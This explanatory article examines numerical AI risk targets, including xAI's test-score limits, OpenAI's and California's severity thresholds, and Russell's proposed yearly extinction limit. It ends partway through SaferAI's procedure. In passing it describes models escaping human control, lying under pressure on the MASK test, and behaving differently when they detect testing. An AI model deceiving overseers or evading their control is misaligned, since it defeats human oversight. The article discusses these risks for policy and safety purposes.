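# Setting quantitative AI risk targets before there is a known way to meet them

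## What a quantitative risk target is and what it means to lack a mechanism

A quantitative risk target for artificial intelligence (AI) is a numerical level of risk from AI systems that somebody wants to reach or not exceed, such as a yearly probability of a given harm. Some people propose such targets without knowing how anyone could meet them.

The numbers differ widely in what they measure. xAI, which makes the Grok models, says in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a limit on the chance of human extinction from AI. In an interview published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025),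 Russell argued that if people accept a one in ten million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

xAI could check its rule by running the test. On a set of 200 restricted questions, say, a model that answers nine passes and a model that answers ten fails. What a pass means for anybody's safety is much less clear. Before harm follows, a person has to ask such a question outside the test, get help that was not available elsewhere, and then succeed in making a weapon. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, puts it bluntly: compliance with the limit provides little evidence of safety. Russell's number has the opposite trouble. It concerns the harm itself, and no test yields it.

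In the technical sense, risk is the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from international safety standards. Russell's number is a risk in this sense, with extinction as the harm and 1 in 100 million a year as the likelihood. xAI's number is a test score that the company used in place of a risk.

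A target's status matters as much as its size. A target becomes a threshold when somebody attaches a consequence to crossing it, such as a halt or an extra safeguard. It becomes a commitment when a particular organisation promises to meet it, and it remains an aspiration as long as nobody is accountable for missing it. Russell's figure is an aspiration today, but Russell wants it to become a legal threshold. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that the developer would have to show before release that the risk of losing control fell below a defined limit. xAI's 1 in 20 was a threshold and a commitment from the start, because the company made release depend on it. The company could also withdraw it, and the number does not appear in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June.

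### Thresholds in company policies

xAI's document belongs to a type known as a frontier safety framework: an AI company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The wording left them free to define those thresholds by estimates of risk, by what a model can do, or by other factors.

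Most AI developers chose capability thresholds over risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold limits what a system can do, and developers use it as a proxy for risk. An example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Aviation regulators can limit catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little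 history to draw on, and their systems may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

In principle, a risk threshold can still be used indirectly to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues describe. A regulator or company first fixes the risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a system's abilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the threshold if nobody added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. A company that instead starts by naming an ability that sounds dangerous has established only that harm is possible. It may have set the limit needlessly low, and it may have allowed far more risk in one field, such as cyberattacks, than in another.

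Few companies have taken the first step of defining their risk tolerance, the total amount of risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on this, partly because the companies relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

A number for risk also needs a baseline. An absolute threshold limits the total risk, while a marginal threshold limits what one system adds to a baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use quite different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's. They warn that total risk can climb unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each new model may add at most a tenth of a percentage point to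 the yearly chance of some disaster, compared with the model before it. Ten models in a row could each meet that limit and together raise the yearly chance by a full percentage point.

Some targets specify a proportional reduction but not a level. "Halve the risk" could mean a fall from 20% to 10%, or from two in a million to one in a million. Converting a proportion into a level requires an estimate of the present risk, and the result depends heavily on how that estimate is worded. Russell said in the same interview that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates a 25% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity, with no period attached. If the 25% applies to the next 25 years, the equivalent constant yearly chance is about 1.1%, more than a million times Russell's 1 in 100 million.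 If it applies to a century, the yearly chance is about 0.29%, some 290,000 times Russell's figure. These ratios also compare different outcomes, since catastrophic harm is a wider category than extinction.

### Three states of knowledge

A mechanism is one or more known interventions that would bring the risk to the target if people carried them out. Whether one exists depends on the target as well as the technology. xAI had ordinary methods for keeping a model under 1 answer in 20. It trained its models to refuse, gave them standing instructions, and filtered what users typed and what the models wrote. The same methods might well have fallen short if the rule had required fewer than 1 answer in 10 million when users were trying to trick the model.

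Sometimes people know what would work but are unwilling to accept the losses it would cause. For instance, a company could filter out every question that touches on dangerous biology, but it would lose biologists as customers. The argument is then about who should bear those losses.

In other cases, there is a plausible method, but nobody has shown that it is good enough. One example is xAI's 2026 plans for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company relies on closer oversight of its models, training against deception, and trials in sealed-off computer environments. Each could plausibly help, but xAI does not quantify how much, and it concedes that the probabilities of particular scenarios are hard to predict.

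For some targets, nobody knows any way to meet them. In a written statement to the US Senate, Russell cited a lack of understanding of how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and how to be certain that it stays safe. The companies' own documents give some support to this view. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates their measures against loss of control as vastly underdeveloped, and notes that the companies typically describe open research directions where they should describe safeguards.

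The debate over targets without a mechanism concerns cases where the route to the target is untested or unknown. The line between the two is often a matter of judgement, since a method that one researcher thinks promising may seem to another like no method at all. A developer can also always meet the target by not building the system. Russell signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and on that view a target that nobody can meet means that the system should not be released. A company that intends to build the system anyway will take the same target to mean that it must find a new method. People who say that a target has no mechanism usually mean that there is no known way to meet it and still build the system.

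### What makes a goal useful

Philosophers have studied what a goal needs if setting it is to do any good. Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, call a goal "achievement-inducing" when setting it helps to bring it about. Olsson (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, writes the idea as an inequality, for an agent S and a goal G:

P(S attains G | S sets G) > P(S attains G)

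In other words, the agent is more likely to attain the goal after setting it. Taken literally, the formula rules out any goal that nobody can fully attain, which would include Sweden's Vision Zero, the policy that in the long run no one should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Olsson therefore also counts partly attaining a goal or coming closer to it. Trivial goals pass the test easily, since people who set out to raise a hand nearly always manage it, so Olsson uses the test only to choose among goals that are already worth having. *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2009), a later paper by the same Edvardsson, adds that a goal people would have reached anyway represents no real commitment.

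Edvardsson and Hansson name four properties that make a goal achievement-inducing, and each of them comes in degrees.

*Precision* means that the goal specifies a direction, an amount of change, and a deadline, whereas "Make AI safer" specifies only a direction.

*Evaluability* means that people can tell whether they have reached a goal and how far they still have to go. Olsson's example of failure is a plan to cut an air pollutant to a level far below what anyone can measure, so nobody would know if the air reached it. Knowing the remaining distance is a separate requirement, and it may matter more for a remote goal. A traveller to Geneva has to recognise the city on arrival, but also has to know along the way whether the road leads there.

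*Approachability* means that people can get at least some way towards the goal. Olsson breaks it down into how close they can come, how certain they can be of doing so, and what it would cost.

*Motivity* is a goal's power to make people want to act. It has both an intensity and a duration, and a goal that motivates people for a month may not motivate them for ten years.

A goal can have high motivity and no approachability, as the perpetual motion machine shows. This goal is precise enough, and anyone can evaluate a candidate by waiting to see whether it stops. Inventors pursued it for centuries without getting any closer, because the conservation of energy rules such a machine out, but before the nineteenth century they had no firm way of knowing that. People who adopt a target with no known route are in a similar position. They cannot yet tell whether the goal is out of reach or nobody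 has begun to approach it, and their enthusiasm is no evidence either way. Vision Zero is different, since every crash barrier brings it a little nearer, even if road deaths never reach zero. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) cautiously defends goals of that sort.

Properties that help a goal guide action can make it less inspiring. In an example Olsson takes from Edvardsson and Hansson, a sports team may play better when told to "beat all opponents hands down" than when given a schedule of required winning margins, although the schedule gives more guidance. Their remedy is to combine an inspiring main goal with precise, checkable sub-goals. In AI, the main goal could be a limit on the probability of catastrophe, with capability thresholds and test scores as sub-goals. This only works if meeting the sub-goals brings the main goal closer. Edvardsson Björnberg imagines a police department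 that wants to solve more violent crimes and adopts the sub-goal of removing from its list any sex crime still unsolved after three weeks. This raises the percentage of crimes solved without solving any more of them. The complaint against xAI's 1 in 20 figure is likewise that a sub-goal can be met without advancing the main goal.

These criteria imply two ways a risk target can fail. A target is unfalsifiable, and so breaks the criterion of evaluability, if no feasible observation would show that people had missed it. A yearly extinction limit of 1 in 100 million clearly risks being unfalsifiable. If the world met that limit, we would expect a century without extinction, but humanity would also survive the century about nine times in ten if the true yearly chance were 1 in 1,000.

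An abandoned target is one that its owner drops, postpones or weakens once it becomes burdensome or is about to be missed. The target loses its motivity, particularly its capacity to keep its owner working towards it, often because it proved less approachable than the owner had supposed. A company that replaces a useless test with a better one has not abandoned its target. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* says outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment unless companies publish their changes and the reasons for them. Making a target easier to check can also make its owner more likely to abandon it. Missing a target that anyone can check is embarrassing, which gives the owner a reason to drop it early that would not exist if nobody could check it.

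There are three main views on such targets. Russell and others would set the number first, and developers would then have to find a way to meet it or wait until they could. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell urging governments to fix acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Others would set only targets that people have reason to think achievable, because a goal that nobody knows how to reach gives no guidance and encourages people to abandon it. A third group would not base decisions on probabilities of catastrophe at all, because they doubt that anyone can estimate them well enough to enforce a limit.

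## The numbers in company frameworks, laws and proposals

As of late 2026, few of the numbers that companies and lawmakers use to describe AI dangers are risks in the technical sense, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its size. Most give either the size of a harm without its likelihood or a score on a test. The only two yearly probabilities are still proposals, both from people outside the companies.

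### Severity without a probability

OpenAI built its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, around "severe harm", which a footnote defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, but the definition includes no probability. It would cover both a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing such harm and one with a 1 in 10 million chance.

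OpenAI introduced the current version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 18 August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, which places its new model Astra at the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra is the first model to reach that level.

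California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a much lower line. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and xAI quotes its definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote to the version of December 2025. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

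- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's only guide to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material", with no figure attached. Two companies could both comply while one accepted a 1% yearly chance of such an incident and the other accepted one in a million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A numerical limit is much easier for the state to enforce than a promise to keep risk "acceptable", so the law may discourage the precision that would make frameworks useful to outsiders.

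OpenAI now uses two severity thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations in California and Europe, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its older *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If those phrases mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the older threshold is at least 40 times higher in lives and 200 times higher in money. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the *Preparedness Framework* serves the company's own approach and can go beyond what the law requires.

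California's law led xAI to change a number in its *Risk Management Framework*. In August 2025, the framework focused on requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism (xAI, 2025). By December, xAI had replaced that line with California's definition, which lowered the threshold to 50 deaths and also counted serious injuries. The change widened the set of harms that xAI undertook to look at, but it did not affect how much risk of those harms the company would accept.

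### Test scores

For the second of these questions, xAI relied on tests. Besides its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, it set a limit for loss of control, using a test called MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). MASK compares a model's answer to a neutrally asked question with its answer to the same question under pressure to lie. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time.

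xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive makes loss of control more likely. It conceded that a model might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested. It is also unclear how firmly xAI held to the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company as saying that the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The post points out that the published rule contained no such exception.

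In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) planned to limit what a model knows, as opposed to what it is willing to answer. The draft gave the threshold on a test of practical virology as "X%", with 15% as an example, and listed an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists. The August version kept the test but dropped the threshold. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

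In both 2025 versions, xAI promised further thresholds tied to other tests. The June 2026 framework has none of them and also omits the two limits xAI had already set. Instead, xAI commits to proceeding only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The company has since begun calling itself SpaceXSI, as in its *Terms of Service* (2026).

### Tiers in place of numbers

The June framework follows the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security, published in 2025, covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Signatories must say in advance how they will decide whether each of these risks is acceptable. Normally they do this by defining tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any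 the model has reached. Signatories may also use estimates of risk to define the tiers. They must leave a safety margin and explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable.

The code also requires an estimate of each risk's probability and severity, but the estimate can be qualitative, such as "moderate". Signatories therefore need a measurable criterion but not a number for the risk itself, and the code sets no maximum level of risk for all signatories. In the previous section's terms, it requires capability thresholds and makes risk thresholds optional.

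OpenAI's response is measurable only in a loose sense. The company describes its tiers for biological and chemical weapons as quantifying what a model can do, but it defines them entirely in words. A model reaches the second tier if it can give novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is a strength because it keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, but OpenAI still decides how much extra help is too much.

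OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its framework sets no maximum acceptable probability. According to the framework, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as if it had. This partly makes up for the missing limit, because it puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe, without requiring anyone to calculate a risk.

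xAI is vaguer. Its framework refers to tiers for each category of risk but does not print them. The passage on judging the risk that remains after safeguards matches the one in OpenAI's document word for word, including a promise of "appropriate safety margins". In OpenAI's case a reader can at least look up the tiers to which the margins apply.

One of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a ratio. The threshold, which covers AI that improves AI, describes a model that would let the company make a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI could check this against its own records, but the ratio measures the speed of research, and a fivefold speed-up does not translate into any particular chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are also tiers, and their numbers are only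 labels.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for federal rules in the United States. The government would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, based on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal agencies would have six months to publish them and would have to supply any numbers. Companies now decide for themselves how much protection is enough. The proposal would end that, but it doesn't specify how much risk the safest permissible model may carry.

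### Probabilities per year

Shortly after the US election of November 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would set that limit. Developers could still build general-purpose systems if they showed a regulator that a model's risk of loss of control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", which the article describes as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors.

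The word "say" marks the figure as an illustration. The target still specifies a harm, a likelihood and a period, and it would bar a developer who could not meet it from building the system. Russell's limit has the same parts.

| Number | Source | What it measures | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI | Severity | Still in use in September, under revision |
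| More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | California's SB 53 | Severity of a single incident | Law |
| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | xAI | Test score | Dropped by June 2026 |
| Dishonest less than half the time on MASK | xAI | Test score | Dropped by June 2026 |
| A generation of progress in one-fifth of the 2024 time | OpenAI | Capability | Still in use in September, under revision |
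| 0.002% a year for each model | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Probability of loss of control | Proposal |
| 1 in 100 million a year, or lower | Russell | Probability of extinction | Proposal |

Only the last two rows can be compared directly with an estimate of the danger. Suppose somebody puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years at 10% and assumes that it is the same every year. The yearly chance *p* then satisfies

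(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.9

which gives a *p* of about 0.53%. That is roughly 260 times the treaty figure and more than 500,000 times Russell's. Anyone who holds this view and adopts either target is asking for a very large change, and the 10% is only an example. Somebody who starts from 1% over 20 years would still be about 25 times above the treaty figure and 50,000 times above Russell's.

None of the documents in the table contains a relative target, but the same arithmetic would apply to one. A policy that cut a 10% risk tenfold would be an enormous achievement, but the remaining 1% would still be far above both yearly limits. A claim that some policy would achieve such a cut is a forecast, and it becomes a target only when somebody commits to delivering the cut.

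The two yearly limits differ by a factor of 2,000, mostly because they start from different nuclear power figures. The Observatory took 1 in 50,000 a year as the accepted limit for reactors, while Russell started from 1 in 10 million for a meltdown, which is 200 times stricter. Russell then made the limit for extinction ten times stricter than the one for a meltdown, which accounts for the rest of the gap. At the strict end of Russell's range, 1 in a billion, the two limits differ by a factor of 20,000.

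The treaty also limits the chance of losing control of a model, while Russell limits the chance of extinction. Humanity might survive a loss of control, so a given chance of losing control implies a smaller chance of extinction. If one loss of control in 2,000 ended in extinction, a single model at the treaty's limit would meet Russell's limit exactly. If half did, the treaty would allow 1,000 times as much extinction risk as Russell would. The treaty's limit also applies to each model separately. If a hundred models were each just under the limit and failed independently, the chance that at least one escaped control would be almost 0.2% a year. Russell's limit covers extinction from AI as a whole, so a regulator would have to divide it among all the systems in use.

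### How outsiders have scored the companies

Two assessments of the companies' frameworks found quantitative limits to be a weak point. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Companies received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that the framework did not mention the matter. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

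Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The best scores for defining a risk tolerance were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI. Companies did better on the criterion that accepted a description in words. Meta earned 75% on it for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and xAI earned 50% for its threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion. No company scored above 10% for combining severity with probability. Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI, saying the thresholds were exploratory.

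These scores assess written frameworks, and a company may manage risk better or worse than its framework suggests. The researchers also describe their standard as aspirational. At least one judgement looks harsh. They report that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model, but xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 seems to be one.

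The study's "peer ceiling" is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. This company would reach 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest ceiling of the four areas. A real company could therefore improve its governance largely by copying competitors, but it would have almost nobody to copy if it wanted a justified numerical limit on risk. This suggests that reluctance to publish such limits is not the only obstacle.

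Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than safety frameworks. For the summer edition, seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies from A+ to F in six domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The four indicators behind the framework grades have the same headings as SaferAI's four areas, so the two assessments are not wholly independent.

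The index found that the companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some lacked quantitative thresholds. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. The emphasis on numbers is unsurprising, since Russell sat on the panel.

xAI, one of the few companies that had published numerical limits for release, received a D for its framework and an F overall. The index judged its thresholds effectively non-binding, because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. On paper xAI had made release depend on both of its limits, but its explanation for Grok Code Fast 1 supports the index's judgement. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not take xAI's June framework into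 account.

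## The case for setting the number first

People who would set the number first regard acceptable risk as a question of values. An engineer can estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse, but has no special authority to decide how much risk the people crossing it should accept. If acceptable risk were whatever engineers could achieve, the public would have to accept more danger when engineers were worse at safety.

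Some safety regulators already decide how much risk is acceptable partly separately from what it would cost to reduce it. Koessler and colleagues describe a British framework, since copied in many industries, that sets two limits. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a British nuclear plant, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death for a member of the public, and the lower limit is 1 in a million. Russell's limit for AI resembles the upper limit.

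How much risk is worth taking always depends partly on what engineers can build, because that affects both the benefits and the alternatives. People accept more risk when they have more to gain, so a cancer patient may accept side effects that nobody would tolerate from a cold remedy. But a developer's difficulty in meeting a limit is not by itself a reason to think the limit is too strict.

### Russell's argument from nuclear power

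Russell's comparison with a nuclear meltdown rests only on the judgement that extinction is far worse than a meltdown, so the acceptable probability of extinction must be lower. People can make that judgement without knowing how AI works or how to make it safe.

The starting figure of 1 in 10 million a year is shaky. Koch's *Germansplaining* reports a talk in which Russell put the accepted chance of a meltdown at 1 in a million. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limits as 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. If we start from 1 in 10,000 and, like Russell, make the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, we get a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. Amodei's 25% chance of catastrophe, spread over 25 years, would still be more than a thousand times the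 looser limit. The danger is therefore far too high whichever of these starting points we use, although the exact limit depends heavily on the choice.

Russell would also put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with makers of medicines and aircraft. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he gave the US Senate no number and conceded that "safe" was still too poorly defined to serve as a requirement. He proposed that developers start by proving that a system would not do certain things, such as copy itself or break into other computers. He expected such rules to have the added benefit of making developers do more research on predictable and controllable AI.

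The rule would make companies do work they would otherwise put off. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, by Gardels, quotes Russell as saying that people in the companies admit they do not know how to solve the control problem and are "not really even working on it", because they have to get the next version out before their competitors do. That account is second-hand and surely too sweeping, since the leading companies publish research on the problem. But if it is even partly right, there is no known way to meet a target partly because nobody has required one. Russell adds that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did. A limit that bound every company would meet that condition, whereas a company that adopted one alone would fall behind.

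Companies argue that nobody can require them to meet a limit on risk because they do not know how to comply. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question-and-answer session, records Russell's answer that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations". Russell imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating the passengers, and the breeders say they cannot guarantee safety because they don't know how the birds work.

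This is a good answer to the claim that ignorance exempts a developer from regulation, but it does not explain how a regulator would recognise a system that complied. According to Stellar Moments, quantitative risk assessment of today's language models is impossible, partly because nobody understands how they work and hostile users search for weaknesses. Under Russell's rule, that ignorance would count against release. The rule could work without a good method for measuring risk, as long as regulators could recognise a bad safety argument and were prepared to reject it.

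### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in 2025 with three MIT students that AI developers calculate the "Compton constant" themselves. Dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, describes this as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark estimates the danger at 90%, and quotes him as saying it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it".

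The Compton constant is an estimate, so it does not by itself set an acceptable level of risk. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated it by a common method and the figure came out high, the public would demand limits. There are some signs of this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that people outside the companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm, and compares them to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Yet company leaders have been giving figures of 10% to 25% for years, and no government has responded with a numerical limit.

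The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project that built the first atomic bomb. Some members of the project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to dev.ua, the test went ahead because Compton had calculated the odds at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. But according to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, he decided to halt the project if the chance exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated figure then came out slightly lower. That limit is about nine times higher than 1 in 3 million, but if Buck is right, Compton set it before knowing the answer, as Russell wants governments to do for AI.

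Other accounts are less reassuring. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that by one account the physicist Enrico Fermi had put the probability of ignition as high as 10%, and that physicists calculated it was impossible only after the test. They had made rougher calculations during the war, though their fullest report dates from 1946. In every version, a handful of people decided in secret how much risk everyone else would run. Russell objects to companies doing the same with AI, and *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let them.

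### Whether any agreed number is better than none

Some campaigners for international limits on AI care less about the exact number than about having one. Physics and ethics don't determine the right risk limit for a reactor, so regulators could have chosen a number ten times higher or lower than 1 in 10,000. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is similarly arbitrary, but drivers and police can both act on it.

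Existing limits look arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, and that few had weighed costs and benefits systematically. These industries still operate under those limits.

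Anyone who approves a capability threshold also chooses how much risk to accept, usually without saying so. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI, describes a conversation its staff often had about the safeguards in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One person says that a certain tier of capability is too dangerous even with the planned safeguards, because it could lead to more than a million deaths. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and, when asked, calls this acceptable because it would be hard to get much lower and not building the system would be at least as risky. Their apparent disagreement about safeguards was really about how much risk to accept.

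A bad number can still do harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a risk tolerance with "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. A developer that ran that risk every year would have a 65% chance of contributing to such damage within a decade. The example only shows the form a tolerance might take, but a government that adopted it would officially approve a risk that the public might well reject if asked.

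### Using a threshold as one consideration among several

Koessler and colleagues make a more guarded case. They argue that risk thresholds can correct capability thresholds that are needlessly strict or lax, and can also express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in one unit, such as expected deaths, so that safety spending goes where it prevents the most harm. They admit that risk estimates could achieve this without any threshold. A threshold adds a consequence to the estimate, which a company could otherwise ignore.

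A company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable. Fixing the limit beforehand makes this harder, but the company may then be tempted to report a lower risk instead, and the calculations are uncertain enough to allow it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies divide the work among separate assessors. Each could judge one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total.

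Another argument for setting a risk threshold is that it does not specify which safeguards companies must use, so a regulator need not lock in methods that may soon be out of date. This matters most when there is no known way to meet the threshold. Companies have to find their own way to meet it, and they gain if they find a cheaper one. But the regulator has to judge whether each company's risk estimate is sound, which takes a great deal of expertise.

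The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. The record of past failures is short, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem when they decide which consequences a person is liable for, and that regulators could likewise specify which harms count. They also accept that people will disagree about how to value lives or future generations, but they argue for starting the public debate soon because companies already settle such questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

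They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would use the thresholds to help set capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design. If an estimate exceeded a risk threshold, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. As estimates improved, the risk thresholds would count for more in decisions.

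This is sensible if the estimates are poor and the safeguards are roughly adequate, but less helpful if the safeguards do not exist. A company could record that its estimated risk was far above the threshold, conclude that the estimate was unreliable or the benefits large, and continue. The paper explicitly allows a company to keep a capability threshold for either of those reasons. Russell's proposal would not allow this, so it is more demanding and depends more on risk estimates that nobody yet trusts.

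### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

SaferAI has set out in most detail how a number for society's total risk could govern what a developer does from day to day. Campos and colleagues would have the developer do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to cut corners. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Set the risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Regulators should do this through a democratic process, and until they do, companies should publish their own.
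2. Divide the tolerance among the different dangers, like a budget. A company that concentrates on coding might give cyberattacks a larger share.
3. Describe the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to each harm, and estimate their probabilities.
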